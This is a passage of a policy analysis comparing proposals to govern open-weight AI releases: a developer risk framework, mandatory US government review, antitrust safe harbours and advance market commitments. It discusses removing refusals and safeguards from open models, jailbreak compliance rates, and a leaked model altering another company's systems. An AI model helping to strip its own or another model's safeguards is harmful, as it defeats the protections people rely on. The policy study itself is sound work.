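The first stage leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is questionable, because a company can shut down a closed model that escapes from a test but not a stranger's copy of an open one.

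A larger weakness is that the developer chooses the margin, runs the tests and makes the decision, and no outside body can overrule it. The framework cites the staged release of Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as a good example, but does not say which zone the model was in. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox. That does not prove Z.ai was wrong to publish the model, but outsiders cannot judge the decision without knowing which zone the model was in and why.

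Still, many of the leading open models are Chinese, and Chinese developers may find rules that one of them helped write easier to accept than rules from Washington. A regulator could also adopt the tests without letting the developer decide the result.

### Extending government review to open models

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposes ending the reported exemption for open models and having Congress make the review permanent and mandatory. Developers would have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level, and the government would ban models that failed. Repositories such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon would have to stop offering banned models. Foreign models would have to meet the same requirements to enter the American market.

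MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. A contractor's mistake during a security test let version 1.1, a closed model, reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. He argues that this plan is no reason to test version 1.2 less rigorously. He is right, and the plan is arguably a reason to test it more, since Meta could not correct copies of it after release.

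MacCarthy is less convincing on safeguards. Critics say that testing an open model is pointless because people can strip out its safeguards in minutes. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. But the operator of a closed model can close the account of someone who tries. His reply also leaves open whether a model should pass if it is safe only while its refusals are intact. Reviewers could avoid this by testing a version without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

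Another objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a file that spreads worldwide within minutes. MacCarthy compares such a ban to gun laws, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. But a ban, like a recall, would work better against casual misuse through commercial hosts than against a determined group with a private copy. Banning a model before publication would be much more effective, but would probably face a constitutional challenge.

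Some critics distrust the people who would design the review. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and others worry that closer scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks that many of the safety concerns are genuine but that large laboratories also have a commercial interest in them. The newsletter Interconnects opposes any ban or indefinite delay. A deadline for each review would prevent indefinite delays, but MacCarthy does not propose one.

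### One release under two schemes

Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that is good at hacking. Asked ten times to carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network, the model refuses all ten times. After the company trains it to stop refusing, it succeeds in six of ten attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a similar test. Suppose also that eight successes would be unacceptable in a closed model, and that the company follows the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework and sets its red line for open models at five. Except for the Kimi K3 result, these numbers are invented, because neither scheme provides any.

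| | Concordia AI and Z.ai framework | MacCarthy's review |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The altered model | Not specified |
| Unacceptable score | Five, because the release is open | Eight, if the rule is the same for open and closed models |
| Model's score | Six | Six without refusals, zero with them |
| Decision | Suspend the release | Allow the release |
| Who decides | The company | The government |

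The framework is stricter here because it accounts for the company losing control of the weights once it publishes them. The company could still sell access through its own servers, where the limit of eight would apply. Under MacCarthy's review, the company could publish the weights regardless of which version the reviewers tested.

If the altered model succeeds nine times, the framework still requires the company to suspend the release, but a company short of money could change its red line or publish anyway. MacCarthy's scheme would make publishing illegal, provided the reviewers had tested the altered version. If they had tested only the original, the more dangerous model would also pass.

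A law could combine the framework's test and lower threshold with MacCarthy's ban. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could also block a release, but only if the model was above the Act's compute threshold and the danger was imminent.

### Rewarding developers for safe releases

American laboratories want to cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, which examines agreements to slow AI development, says existing exemptions give only partial protection. The laboratories have therefore asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from liability for certain kinds of cooperation.

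The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a memo from October 2026, would offer protection to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank's summary, *New Policy Memo*, describes this commitment as an obligation, so a laboratory could not keep the protection if it decided not to publish.

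The aim is to give users an alternative to Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The memo also cites a 2025 test by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, while the American models tested complied with 8%. That difference matters more to a business whose customers might misuse its chatbot than to attackers who can remove the refusals from either country's open models.

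The models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to rivals who want to copy the laboratory's best work. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models may fit this description. There may be fewer over time, because Chinese models keep improving while the level of danger society can accept may not change. If the best Chinese model were too dangerous to publish, an equally capable American one might also fail the evaluation. A release schedule could then pressure the evaluators to approve it. Letting the laboratory meet its obligation with a weaker model would reduce that pressure.

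Protecting companies from antitrust liability carries a risk. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that companies that jointly set safety thresholds can use them to keep competitors' models off the market. Independent evaluators would reduce this risk, as long as the companies did not choose them or write their tests.

Hedlin instead proposes an advance market commitment, in which a government promises to buy or reward a product before anyone has made it. The US government would set criteria for performance and safety, and pay American developers only when they delivered open models that met them. It would take no shares in the companies. Hedlin estimates that this would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would also favour secure American open models for agencies that need to customise a model or run it themselves. Closed laboratories could sell "distillation rights", which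 would let open developers legally train on the closed models' answers.

One argument for this plan is that the United States is well placed to invent safeguards that people cannot easily remove. It could share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also thinks the two countries could more easily agree on safety rules if both had frontier open models, because each would be giving up something comparable.

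Paying on delivery suits an uncertain technology because the government would lose little if nobody managed to build such safeguards. But it would have to withhold payment until outsiders had tried and failed to break them. A developer whose safeguards failed this test would not be paid but could still publish its model.

A good, safe American model might attract many ordinary users. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* predicts that people will choose the best models wherever they come from. But criminals would choose whichever model helped them most, so releasing a safe model would not reduce the danger from an unsafe one already available.

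### What the proposals leave open

The Manhattan Institute's and Hedlin's schemes cover only companies that accept the offer, and they can punish a company only by withholding the benefit. The other three could restrict a release, at least on paper:

| Question | Tiered release | Concordia AI and Z.ai framework | MacCarthy's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model in scope? | If it exceeds risk thresholds that institutes have yet to set | If it is near the frontier in a dangerous field | If it is highly capable and available in the US |
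| Does openness remove duties? | No, it requires more evidence of safety | No, it lowers the threshold for precautions | No, the duties are the same |
| Can developers perform the duties? | Yes, before release | Yes, before release | Yes, if the review comes before release |
| Who is responsible for copies? | Approved researchers, for restricted models | Left open | Hosts and repositories, for banned models |
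| Can anyone enforce it? | Not until it becomes law | No | Yes, within the US |

All three schemes depend on a model's capability, so they can cover efficient models that stay below a compute threshold. But someone has to notice a capable model before its developer publishes it. A small laboratory might not test its model for dangerous abilities, and a regulator might not know the model exists. Rules based on a company's spending would probably miss such a laboratory too. China's draft export control would require developers of the largest models to register a planned release with the government, but none of the three schemes includes such a requirement.

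Altered copies are another gap. After a model passes review, someone could train it on new data that makes it much better at hacking than the reviewers expected. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. They propose that repositories check users' identities and monitor use, but note that people often upload altered versions without the original licence's restrictions. MacCarthy would ban models that fail review, but does not say who should test a modified version of one that passed.

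The hardest case is a release from a country that has not joined the agreement. If a laboratory there published a model that had failed every other country's tests, American law could still require Hugging Face to remove it and bar American cloud companies from running it. Losing access to the American market would not worry a laboratory that only gives its models away. People elsewhere could keep downloading the model, and some would send copies to the United States.

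MacCarthy would address this through agreements, above all with China, since the two governments already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams. An agreement with China would cover many of the strongest open developers, so it would be worth having even if no other country signed. It would not bind developers in other countries, and as more countries joined, those that stayed out could attract more developers who wanted to avoid the rules.

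The remaining option is to make dangerous models less useful to attackers. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs skill, materials and a laboratory as well as a model's advice. Governments can control some of these, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders, and this works wherever the model came from. Özcan and colleagues also recommend tighter controls on laboratory equipment, along with national teams to detect and respond to attacks that use AI. A cyberattack needs no such materials, so defenders would have to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.
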